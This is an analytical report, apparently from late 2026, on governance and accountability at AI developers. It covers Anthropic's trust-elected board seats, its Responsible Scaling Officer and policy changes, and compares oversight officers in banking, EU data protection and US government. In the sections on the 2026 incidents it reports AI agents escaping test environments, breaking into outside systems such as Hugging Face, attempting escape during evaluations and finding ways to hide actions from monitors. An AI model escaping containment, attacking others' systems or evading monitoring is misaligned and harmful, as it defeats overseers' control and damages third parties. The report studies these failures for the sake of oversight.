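
### Four of seven, or three of six

The trust's first director was Jay Kreps, a software executive, who joined the board in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined in April. Anthropic did not identify Liddell as the trust's choice when it appointed him, but loops worked it out from the fact that stockholders had already filled all their seats. Narasimhan's arrival gave directors elected by the trust four of the seven board seats, their first majority.

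The majority held by trust-elected directors lasted less than two months. Kreps resigned on 22 May, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. That left three directors elected by the trust (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three elected by stockholders (Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, a venture investor).

On loops' reading of the certificate in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director himself and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The empty seat therefore changes who wins a vote that divides the board according to who elected whom:

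- With all seven seats filled, the trust's directors win by 4 to 3.
- With Kreps's seat empty, the vote is 3 to 3 and Dario Amodei decides.

This requires all six directors to vote with the people who elected them, and there is no evidence that they do. Directors owe the company the same duties whoever elected them. Hastings might think a delay unnecessary, or Razavi might worry more than Hastings does about what an accident would cost investors. The trust can't tell its directors how to vote on a release. It can only choose people whose judgement it trusts and replace them if it loses confidence.

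Amodei would have an obvious conflict of interest if the board voted on whether to dismiss him, so on loops' reading he could not break a tie in that vote. If he also did not vote, the trust's three directors could outvote the other two. Anthropic was expected to amend its certificate again for its IPO, so the tie-break rule may have changed since.

The seat was still vacant on 7 October. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists no new director between 26 October, the date of the filing, and 10 November, when the company began presenting its shares to investors. The trust may therefore have lacked a majority of the sitting directors for about six months, including the months when Anthropic prepared one of the largest share sales in history. The filing's wording allows for this, because Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" board, which includes vacant seats.

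The trustees may have had good reasons to take their time. They were short of members themselves, and many people who have run a technology company have investments or business ties that would conflict with the post. The trustees can also elect someone if a dispute with management looks likely, unless an unpublished agreement limits that power. thezvi adds that one of the trust's seats follows a more complicated rule than the others, which could matter because the trust's majority depends on a single seat. Still, it would have been safer to fill the seat in June, because a director elected during a dispute would start without knowing the company, and management could easily portray the choice as hostile.

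The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, lists two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, as the members of the board's safety and risk committee, and a third, Hastings, as lead independent director. Neither committee member has a background in AI safety, though Narasimhan has spent years in an industry that must prove its products safe before it sells them. Critics summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* had already complained that at least one director the trust chose had shown no concern about AI's most extreme risks.

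The same report describes an odd side effect of the trust's power. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a member of its management, on the committee. She cannot choose the directors whom the trust elects, but the trust's power has made it easier for her to help select the others, even though Anthropic created the trust to restrain management.

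If the founders' special share disappears, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Outside investors would need several years to replace the directors they elect, and the trust would still choose the majority.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer and version 3.0

Between elections, the trust has less influence over a release than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the decision with the chief executive. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, was the first officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. Under the version of the policy that took effect that month, the officer approved decisions on training and release, received staff reports of possible breaches, and had to tell the board about serious ones. The post remains in the July 2026 version.

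Kaplan may no longer hold the post. The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*, from November 2026, describes him as head of scientific research and McCandlish as responsible for the design of Anthropic's systems and the policies meant to reduce their risks. McCandlish may have taken the post back, or he may just have related duties.

The officer has had unusual job security but also an unusually large conflict of interest. A co-founder with one of seven votes on the Class F share is harder to push aside than a safety lead whom the chief executive hired last year. The position has also changed hands only once in three years, as far as is publicly known, while OpenAI's head of Preparedness changed much more often. But Forbes estimates that each co-founder owns more than $20 billion of Anthropic shares. Kaplan's other job also put him in charge of much of the research whose risks he had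 to judge, which raises the same problem as OpenAI's decision to put safety inside its research department. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so their charities would lose more from a lower share price than they would, but the founders would still lose billions.

The officer's task changed when version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An officer who thinks the safeguards are too weak can no longer point to a written promise to stop, and has to persuade the chief executive that stopping is wise even when a rival is close behind.

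Anthropic's reason was that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. It has applied similar reasoning to its later calls for the industry to slow down. On thezvi's reading of the registration statement, the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but expects any wider slowdown to include its competitors. The argument has some force, since a pause by one company does little about models that others build. But the argument also weakens the promise most when competition is fiercest, when a company is most likely to cut corners.

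Directors elected by the trust did not have a majority when Anthropic dropped the pledge. They gained one when Narasimhan joined about two months later, so the decision cannot show how they use a majority. They still had some say, because the previous version of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. If Liddell had already taken his seat, the trust had elected three of the six directors. Nothing public suggests that any of them, or any trustee, opposed dropping the pledge. They may have agreed with the decision, or objected in private and been overruled.

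### Whether the trust has overruled management

The trust does not appear to have overruled management in any public decision. It is not known to have removed a director, elected one the founders opposed, or withheld a required approval of a Risk Report. Kreps resigned voluntarily. When Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer of 2026, it presented the pauses as its own decision. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but there is no public sign that it has.

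Like ten years without a veto from a head of safety, this silence could mean that management avoids plans the trust would reject, or that the trustees choose agreeable directors and accept whatever those directors approve. Records of disagreement would help show which is true. The trust could publish, a year late if necessary, how often it questioned a Risk Report, what it asked management to change and whether management agreed. Anthropic could disclose whether it proposed the candidates the trust elected or the trust found them itself. These disclosures would not reveal how a model works. Investors would have little reason to object to learning that the company had delayed or abandoned profitable opportunities, because it has already told them that its public mission may lead it to do so.

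The trustees themselves face little outside questioning. Public stockholders cannot vote them out, and loops notes that the trust does not have to make public filings of its own. The trustees are not known to have regular meetings like those at which California's attorney general can question directors of OpenAI's foundation. When a trustee's one-year term ends, the other trustees decide whether to renew it.

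## What happened to people and decisions after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents at several developers got out of closed test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. The most serious case was the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days and involved some 700 OpenAI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* (Ruwitch, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have reported breaches too.

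Outsiders usually cannot tell what, if anything, went wrong before a departure. The July breach, however, has a known date, and OpenAI admits that its agents carried it out. It is therefore the closest equivalent so far to the accounting restatements that researchers use to test whether directors at other companies are held accountable for failures.

### Who left before the attack, and who left after it

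The order of events rules out some popular explanations.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 10 July | Wired reports that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, is leaving and that safety will merge with research |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |
| End of July | OpenAI reportedly splits up its Preparedness team |
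| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some of its training |
| 3 September | OpenAI starts releasing GPT-6 Astra, with limits |
| 9 September | Paul Christiano joins the foundation's board |
| 20 September | Another model gets onto the internet, and OpenAI pauses training again |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training and, the same day, dismisses three safety researchers |
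| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Heidecke's exit was public a day before the attack began, so OpenAI can't have been punishing him for the breach, though press reports in August often mentioned the two together.

The trouble may have started earlier. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, relays a researcher's account of a training run between May and July in which the agents' misconduct developed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs of escapes before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Managers may have known of such signs in early July, but no public evidence suggests that Heidecke lost his job over them or left because he saw worse coming. OpenAI attributed the merger to the speed at which it was training and releasing models.

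The Preparedness changes came only days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so they could in principle have been a response to it. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company's advances required "more robust" safeguards and closer links between research, safety and security. Dent gives a more commercial background, reporting that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had asked staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

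OpenAI had already decided by 10 July to merge safety with research, so the later change looks more like the next step in that plan than a judgment of the Preparedness team. If OpenAI had blamed the team for the breach, it would probably have said what the team missed. It didn't, and nobody on the team is known to have lost a job. The timing was still poor, because OpenAI was reassigning the people who assess catastrophic risks while it was trying to understand its worst incident.

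### No executive or director appears to have lost a post

By late November 2026, no executive or director at OpenAI appeared to have lost a job, rank or pay because of the breach. The same was true at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

Penalties for executives can be hard to see from outside. OpenAI is privately held and doesn't publish executive pay, so a withheld bonus might never become public. A dismissal can also be presented as a resignation. But the senior people who left OpenAI in the weeks after the disclosure, such as Denise Dresser and Brad Lightcap, worked on sales and special projects, and nothing connects them to the environment the agents escaped from.

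Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, are not known to have been penalized. Glaese's promotion became public the day before the attack, and in August she publicly explained the company's response. No one seems to have left the board's safety committee. Srinivasan compared directors within a single board to see whether those with the closest oversight duties were more likely to leave, and the same comparison here shows no sign of discipline.

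Some departures did follow the breach, but they were of a different kind. David Robinson resigned in the autumn and cited the July attack and the September escape as failures of OpenAI's safety controls, according to Asianet Newsable. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed on 1 October had helped investigate the breach.

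OpenAI never blamed the researchers for the attack, so these dismissals don't fit the definition of scapegoating. But within three months of the attack, OpenAI had lost two people who knew in detail what had gone wrong, while those in charge of the work that went wrong had apparently kept their posts. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, its staff may conclude that investigating a failure puts their careers at more risk than being in charge when it happens.

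There are several possible reasons why no leader faced consequences. One may be that nobody has established which decision was at fault. Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture", and Robinson also blames the culture. If they are right, it is hard to hold any one person responsible (the "problem of many hands"), because hundreds of people make up a culture, although the chief executive influences it most. The board may also have thought that replacing the research leaders would slow the repairs already under way.

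A less flattering explanation is that boards forgive a great deal when business is good, as Jenter and Lewellen's findings suggest. CTech puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $40 billion in August, more than 66% above its level at the end of 2025. This explanation predicts the absence of dismissals, but the others predict it equally well.

Christiano's appointment to the safety committee in September strengthened the board's expertise. The terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring already required some change of this kind by late October, so the appointment was not necessarily a response to the breach.

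### What OpenAI stopped, and who decided

OpenAI changed its decisions much more than its leadership. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause lasted two weeks and covered Astra, a model that was not involved in the attack. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. In the meantime, the company improved the isolation of its test environments and expanded its monitoring.

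This pause may have been less voluntary than it looked. OpenAI had said on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and the company's framework requires a halt at that level. But OpenAI wrote that rule, was already rewriting it, and itself decides when the safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI released Astra in September but limited its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work. This suggests that OpenAI saw the restrictions as a temporary measure for one model rather than a reason to stay out of the field.

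The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. For the next 11 days, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of their environments. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI repaired the flaws. In a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but it did not claim to have made escape impossible.

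Training resumed on 1 October, but the public did not learn this until OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September, was probably the most expensive of these decisions, since the company had planned to release the model in October. But it delayed OpenAI's products only briefly. The company published a safety report on another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and one on GPT-6.2 on 17 November. It isn't clear how either model is related to Astra.

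Brockman said in November that OpenAI had also redirected 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Those engineers would otherwise have worked on products, so this was a real sacrifice. The same article reports that OpenAI ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, citing safety. That may have been a smaller sacrifice, because reports during the summer had already pointed to a 2027 listing.

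OpenAI announced all these decisions in the company's name. Glaese explained the August pause in an interview and called the response "an all-hands-on-deck effort". Saachi Jain, the head of safety, commented on the shelved model. Neither said who had made those decisions. Altman may have ordered every pause himself, delegated the decisions, or acted because the board's committee insisted.

The committee can halt a release, and CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese report from 10 September, says the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra. The report adds that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. He doesn't seem to have commented on them since. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he declined in late 2025 to say whether the committee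 had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter could disclose that the committee had ordered a pause or approved a restart without revealing who said what. Keeping the discussions themselves confidential is useful, because executives may be franker with directors who won't repeat what they hear, and a committee that publicised every disagreement might hear about fewer problems. Christiano, now a member of the committee, wrote on joining that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet apply that standard to the committee.

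### Who questioned OpenAI

Altman has talked about the breach many times, but mostly in settings he could choose. On 29 July he was in Washington to meet senators about OpenAI's coming models (Rozen, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*, 2026). On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley wrote to him to open an investigation, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The letter contained 16 questions (TechSpot, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). It is unclear whether Altman has answered them.

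Hawley's subcommittee held a public hearing on 30 September. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. One of the witnesses was Chris Painter, president of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission. The senators could therefore question an outsider who had seen some of OpenAI's records, but not the chief executive responsible for them. Krishnan (2026) writes in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing closed without agreement on what to do next.

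METR and Redwood Research had much better information than the senators because OpenAI let them examine internal records of the attack. They published their findings in August. In a later trial, described on 22 October, they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

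In Bovens's terms, METR and Redwood could ask questions and pass judgement, but the only consequence they could impose was bad publicity. OpenAI also decided what they saw.

OpenAI decides what the dismissed researchers' successors can see. On 12 September Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR's inclusion shows that it hasn't.

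The arrangement with Apollo is the easiest to assess because Apollo published its terms. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and write two reports on whether models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can say so.

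These are useful protections, but Altman had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

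thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI's announcement presents the assessments as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. thezvi points out that it doesn't mention Altman's promise. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the accord's "morally binding" commitments because companies could simply stop being morally bound.

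### The lawsuits

Courts and state officials are harder for OpenAI to refuse. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation of the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). The legal charity Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued on 29 September for an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

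California subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair competition by misleading people about its safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance. He bases part of his case on more than 80 occasions when, by OpenAI's own count, it lost control of agents during tests. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

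OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major developer has found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July. No court has ruled on the claims.

California has sued both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the safety committee, so the suit also targets the company's overseers. Attorney General Rob Bonta still complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations, so the regular meetings his office gained in the restructuring evidently haven't satisfied him.

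The suit names no executive, but it includes 100 unnamed defendants whom the state could identify later, so it might still target an individual. By contrast, Florida named Altman personally when it sued over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Lawyers usually pursue the company in cases about agents, and Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, said at the panel Keith covered that they aren't going after the model.

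The fines could be tiny. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by both the foundation and the company, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI took in that amount about every five minutes in August. The total might be far higher if a court counted violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation. An order to change how OpenAI trains its models would probably matter more than either sum, because the company couldn't withdraw from it when circumstances changed.

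An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it isn't a response to the attack, although it could become one.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic acted in a broadly similar way. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It presented these steps as its own decisions and is not known to have penalised anyone.

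Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board in May, after the earliest of these tests but two months before anyone outside the company knew about them, and nothing links his resignation to the breaches.

Anthropic also reported that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs, according to Asianet Newsable. It released the model in September. Publishing the figure was transparent, but to judge whether anyone was accountable for the decision to release, outsiders would need to know who reviewed the figure beforehand and whether that person could have blocked the release.

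Bonta said in September that he was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but he has sued only OpenAI. This gives some support to OpenAI's complaint that he has singled it out. He may also have sued only OpenAI because of the scale of the July attack, or because he finished investigating OpenAI first.

Less is known about Meta. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He can replace Meta's board, so the decision to delay was his and he can reverse it. Google and Meta both signed the White House accord. Neither Ruwitch nor CTech lists Google among the developers whose agents broke into other systems, so Google has not yet had to respond to such an incident.

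### Restraint without penalties

On one reading, OpenAI has been held to account even though no leader lost anything. For Bovens, accountability requires only that consequences be possible, and a whole organisation can be held to account. OpenAI explained itself to METR and Redwood, which criticised it in public. It then gave up weeks of training, a planned release and a quarter of its production engineers' time. Dismissing an executive might have achieved less, because staff who expect to lose their jobs over an incident have a reason to hide the next one. OpenAI could count more than 80 losses of control only because people recorded them.

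The other reading is that OpenAI restrained itself. It chose when to stop, for how long and whom to tell. Within about two months, Altman's promise of employee-level access had become a programme with approved contacts. A company can take back what it grants at its own discretion, and it has most reason to do so when a competitor is ahead. Altman told an audience in November that the "race dynamic" was bad and that the moment called for more caution.

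The second reading fits the public evidence better so far. The changes were real, and some were costly. But as far as is publicly known, no body with power over OpenAI has required any of the pauses or questioned whoever made the faulty decisions. The board's committee may have done both in private. California's court could do so in public, but it has only just received the case.

OpenAI set the conditions for the 1 October restart, tested its own repairs, decided that they were good enough and told the public 22 days later. If Kolter had announced on 1 October that his committee had examined the repairs and agreed to the restart, the public would have known who had approved it and whom to question if another model escaped. The announcement would not have lengthened the pause or improved the repairs.

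## How other fields protect oversight officers and record their removal

An American AI developer can usually dismiss its head of safety at any time, for almost any lawful reason, without telling anyone outside the company. Lawmakers and regulators in other fields have decided that this is too easy when someone's job is to object. Some have created protected offices, whose holders an employer can remove only for stated reasons, through a stated body or after notice. Others let the employer remove anyone but require it to put the removal on record.

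### Chief risk officers at banks

A bank's risk officer, like a safety lead, is paid to object to things that make the employer money. In 2009 Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told a committee of MPs that the bank had dismissed him years earlier for warning that it was growing too fast. HBOS denied that this was the reason. The bank had already needed a rescue by the time he testified, so the public learned of his warning too late for it to help.

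The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors from many countries agree standards for banks, covered such dismissals in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). The Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), a draft restatement, set out the safeguards as follows:

- The board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer, and any other change to the post.
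- If the bank removes the officer, it should disclose this publicly.
- The bank should discuss its reasons with its supervisor, the public authority that oversees it.

The first safeguard stops a chief executive from removing the officer alone, and the second stops the bank from doing it quietly. The third is a compromise that lets a supervisor ask for documents and test the bank's explanation without the bank having to publish accusations against a former employee.

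Without the words "other changes", a bank could keep the officer but take away the work. The committee also says the officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee and, in principle, should not hold another senior management post. By that standard, OpenAI should not have put one executive in charge of both research and safety, and Anthropic should not have made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer.

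The Financial Stability Institute's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023) explains that the principles are guidance, which each country applies as it sees fit. Bahrain made the safeguards binding. Under the Central Bank of Bahrain's *HC-6.6.13* (2018), a bank must disclose the removal of its chief risk officer whatever the reason. The provision on dismissals in the Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 3* (2018) requires board approval and an immediate explanation to the central bank, but it doesn't mention telling the public. Bahrain's central bank also considered requiring banks to get its consent before dismissing certain senior staff. According to RegAlert, it chose to require only notification after a bank objected that prior approval was impractical.

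It is hard to tell how well the safeguards work, because a dismissal that a board refuses to approve rarely becomes public. One gap is that an officer can leave under pressure without being formally removed. Citigroup's chief risk officer, Bradford Hu, announced his exit in 2020, a month after a regulator fined the bank $400 million over weaknesses that included its risk management. An internal memo seen by Compliance Week described the decision as his own. That may be true, but a rule about removals would not help an outsider find out.

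The other gap is that a board's right to approve an officer's dismissal does not require it to hire a successor. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

### Data protection officers in the European Union

Many organisations that handle personal data in the European Union must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and checks whether they follow it. The organisation chooses and pays the officer, so it could punish one who finds violations. Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to dismiss or penalise officers for doing their job, or to instruct them how to do it. It also requires officers to report to the highest level of management.

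An employer can get round a ban on dismissing data protection officers for doing their job by giving a different reason. Germany made that harder by allowing dismissal only for just cause, which normally requires grounds serious enough to end the employment at once. The officer's employment stays protected for a year after the appointment ends.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, had to decide whether a country may protect data protection officers more strongly than the regulation does. Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its officer with ordinary notice in 2018. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz*, only German law required the company to have one. Leistritz said it was restructuring and would outsource the work, but German courts did not accept this as just cause. In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice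 allowed the stricter German rule, provided that it does not undermine the regulation. According to Wiggin, a rule would do so if, for example, it kept an officer in post who no longer had the necessary professional qualities.

The case is relevant to AI developers, which often describe changes to their safety teams as reorganisations. Under the German rule, a reorganisation would not be a sufficient reason to remove a protected officer.

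In the other case, X-FAB Dresden's data protection officer also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The company dismissed him as data protection officer in December 2017 because it saw a conflict of interest between the two roles. A state data protection authority had asked for the dismissal, according to JD Supra, but two German courts sided with the officer.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2023 that Germany could require just cause even when a dismissal is unrelated to the officer's tasks, again within limits (SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* gives the wording). It also said that a conflict of interest exists if an officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because officers would be checking their own decisions. Germany's highest labour court ruled in favour of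 X-FAB in June 2023, five and a half years after the first dismissal.

Officers in these cases persuaded several courts that their employers had acted unlawfully, so the protection can be enforced. But it helps only officers who are prepared to sue, and a court may take years to establish why an employer acted as it did.

### Senior managers at British financial firms

In 2013, after the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. This is Bovens's problem of many hands. Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

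A firm must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and send it to the regulator, which must approve the person before they start. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up which manager was responsible for that area. It can penalise that manager if it proves they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

The regime also requires the firm to take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information needed for the job, including unresolved problems. The predecessor usually contributes a handover note. A successor who has read in it that the monitoring is too weak can't easily claim later that they didn't know.

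Mandatory references pass a senior manager's disciplinary record to their next employer. A firm that wants to hire a senior manager must ask previous employers for references covering the past six years. These must include any finding that the person broke the regulators' conduct rules and any resulting discipline. A former employer that discovers misconduct after sending a reference may have to send a correction. Firms can't avoid these duties by signing a confidentiality agreement with the person who leaves.

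The regime has led to few penalties for senior managers. One followed the bank TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018, which locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that a supplier was ready. Penalties may be rare because managers have become more careful, or because cases are hard to prove. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence of improvement, because firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work.

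A similar reference system might need changes to suit AI developers. A developer that believed a researcher had leaked information would have to tell the next employer, even if the researcher disputed it. Firms in Britain must make sure their references are fair and accurate, but a researcher in the position of the three OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would want an independent body to settle the facts first.

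### Directors of American listed companies

Listed companies in the United States report important events on Form 8-K, normally within four business days. If an event happens on a weekend, the count starts on the next business day, according to the 2004 version of the SEC's *Form 8-K*.

Item 5.02 of the form, which covers departures, is meant to stop a company from presenting a boardroom dispute as a routine resignation. If a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies or practices", and an executive officer knows this, the company must describe the disagreement. It must also publish any letter the director writes about the circumstances. The director gets a copy of the company's account and can respond publicly. When a director leaves for any other reason, the company need only report the departure and its date,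 unless it removed the director for cause.

In 2006, Tom Perkins resigned from the board of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard in protest at how its chairman had handled an investigation into leaks. The company reported his exit without the reason, and the SEC found in 2007 that the rule required it to give one. Under SEC staff guidance, which PwC reproduces, a dispute over how a board deals with a suspected leaker now counts as a disagreement about the company's practices. The rule would probably cover a director of a listed AI developer who resigned over the handling of a leak inquiry.

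Directors still seldom state a disagreement. One who complains in public may get fewer invitations to other boards, and may provide evidence for a lawsuit over decisions he or she took part in. Directors also owe the company confidentiality. It is easier to tell the chairman that other commitments have become too demanding, and then the company may have no disagreement to report. A company also doesn't have to file the form if it simply decides not to nominate a director for another term, according to the staff answers that PwC reproduces.

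Item 5.02 of the SEC's Form 8-K has applied to Anthropic since the company went public in November 2026. Jay Kreps had resigned from its board in May, and outsiders could only guess why. If a director resigned today, Anthropic would have four business days to report it and would have to describe any disagreement that led to it. A filing that mentioned no disagreement would also be informative, because the company could face enforcement action if its executives knew of one.

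The rule covers directors but rarely safety leads. The executives it covers are the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and others whose pay the company must disclose individually, usually the best paid. It would cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer only if he also held one of these positions, and the members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are not directors of the company. Meta and Alphabet have been subject to the rule for years without having to report who runs their safety teams. OpenAI is not listed and doesn't have to file.

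Under the staff's guidance, an officer counts as terminated if the company demotes them or takes away so many duties that they no longer do the job. This rule would be worth copying for safety posts, because a developer could not then avoid reporting a change by letting its head of safety keep the title.

### Inspectors general in the US government

Inspectors general look for fraud, waste and misconduct in US government departments. Congress created the system in 1978, after the Watergate scandal. The president can remove them, but since 2008 has had to tell Congress 30 days in advance, so that legislators can ask questions if the removal seems meant to stop an investigation.

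In 2020 President Trump removed two inspectors general and said only that he had lost confidence in them, according to The Washington Times (2025). Congress responded in 2022 by requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Law & Crime).

On 24 January 2025, days after returning to office, Trump ignored the stricter rule and dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without notifying Congress. He dismissed them by a two-sentence email that mentioned "changing priorities", and their departments cut off their access to buildings and computers. Eight of them sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Storch v. Hegseth*.

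The government argued that the president could remove inspectors general without preconditions because the requirement to notify Congress was in a separate sentence of the law (TribLive). In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it obvious that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had fired. If she had reinstated them, he could have notified Congress and removed them again 30 days later. She wrote that losing 30 days in the job was not the kind of irreparable harm that would justify an order (Bloomberg Government, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025).

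The judge in the inspectors general's case postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the court decided for the president and abandoned a precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The case then resumed, and in July the judge told both sides to prepare requests for a final decision without a trial.

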